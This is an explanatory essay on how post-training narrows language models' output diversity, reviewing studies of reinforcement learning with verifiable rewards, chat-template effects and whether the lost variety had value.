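Penalizing only wrong answers is closer to a ban. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that this can improve accuracy without reducing the base model's diversity. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that entropy falls quickly when a model trains only on correct answers and stays higher when it trains only on wrong ones. Either approach alone harmed the model's reasoning. Even penalties don't reproduce exact conditioning. Lowering one token's score with a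 penalty raises the scores of likelier alternatives more than those of rarer ones, whereas exact conditioning would raise them all equally.

The best measurement of narrowing among correct answers comes from d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built a set of problems with several correct solutions each, such as colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours. A program checks every answer and identifies which solution it is, so rewording doesn't count as a new solution. They calculated the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. Exact conditioning on correctness would leave this chance unchanged for every problem.

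For Qwen2.5-3B, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods and five kinds of problem. In Python programming, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. Training could improve accuracy without this loss. Both accuracy and diversity rose when d'Aliberti and colleagues saved one example of each solution the model had found and kept training on all of them equally.

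Larger models' answers can also vary very little. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct. The eight answers to each problem contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. The model had no errors left to remove, but without its base model for comparison, we can't tell how much training reduced its variety.

Such a collapse isn't certain. The versions of Olmo 3 trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's semantic diversity, even though, according to Karouzos and colleagues, the training included no penalty for moving away from the base model.

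### The chat format narrows a model without any new training

Assistants normally receive each request inside a template that marks the turns of the conversation. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without this template, on nine tasks ranging from everyday questions to stories and book recommendations. Each model's weights and sampling settings were the same in both conditions.

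Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories, the average embedding distance between its answers was 0.38 without the template and 0.20 with it. The template also lowered entropy early in the response. Replacing its special markers with the plain words "user" and "assistant" recovered only part of the variety. Asking for creativity within the template increased variety on some tasks, but it barely changed the stories and made book recommendations less varied.

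A ban on content can't explain this difference, because the developers had no reason to forbid more stories in one format than in the other. The template seems to work like the stock openings that led a base model to produce predictable text in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

Some of the extra variety may be poor text. A model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned with the template solved 39% of a set of school math problems with the template and 24% without it. A reward model also rated the answers generated with the template higher.

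However, they fine-tuned another copy of the same base model on the same data without any template. It solved 44% of the problems, and its stories were more varied than the template version's, with an embedding distance of 0.53 compared with 0.42. It scored lower on a programming test, 13% compared with 16%. Still, these results make it hard to argue that good answers simply require less variety.

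### How much of the lost variety was worth having?

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that post-training mostly removes unhelpful text and combines the useful parts of many short answers into one long answer. It compares the base model Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial questions and 50 requests for advice or opinions.

On the controversial questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat version's averaged 412. GPT-4 rated the base model's answers 2.2 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chat version's 4.8. The chat version's answers to the same question also had more words in common. The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat version more often presented both sides. If half of a model's answers say yes and half say no, its position has 1 bit of entropy. If the model always explains both positions,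 that entropy is zero, even though the reader learns more from each answer.

Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that the chat version had lost. They drew five base-model answers to each of the 50 open-ended requests and had GPT-4 judge whether the chat version's answer covered them. The base-model answers with content that the chat answer lacked were mostly unhelpful. This is good evidence that much of the lost variety had little value, though a judge biased toward typical assistant answers might rate unusual ones too low. The argument is also weaker for stories than for questions, since nobody can combine five plots into one story and keep what made each different.

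A ban would explain only the part of this account that concerns unhelpful text. Exact conditioning can remove useless answers, but it cannot replace a short yes or no with a balanced essay unless it forbids the short answers too. Lake and colleagues got much of the same change without any training. When they put three example questions with good answers in the base model's prompt, its helpfulness score on the controversial questions rose to 4.0 and its answers grew to 203 words.

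Karouzos and colleagues reply that some of the loss comes from removing errors and the rest from real narrowing, in proportions that depend on the task, as their Olmo 3 results showed. They compared two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. One had only reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the other was the Think model, answering without written-out reasoning. The first model's correct answers were twice as diverse as the Think model's, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The two models made about the same number of mistakes, so removing errors can't account for the difference.

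This reply doesn't settle the matter for the controversial questions that Lake and colleagues studied, because those answers aren't simply right or wrong. A fair test would record which reasonable positions appear in any of a model's answers before and after training. A balanced essay would then get credit for both sides, while a position that no longer appears in any answer would still count as a loss.
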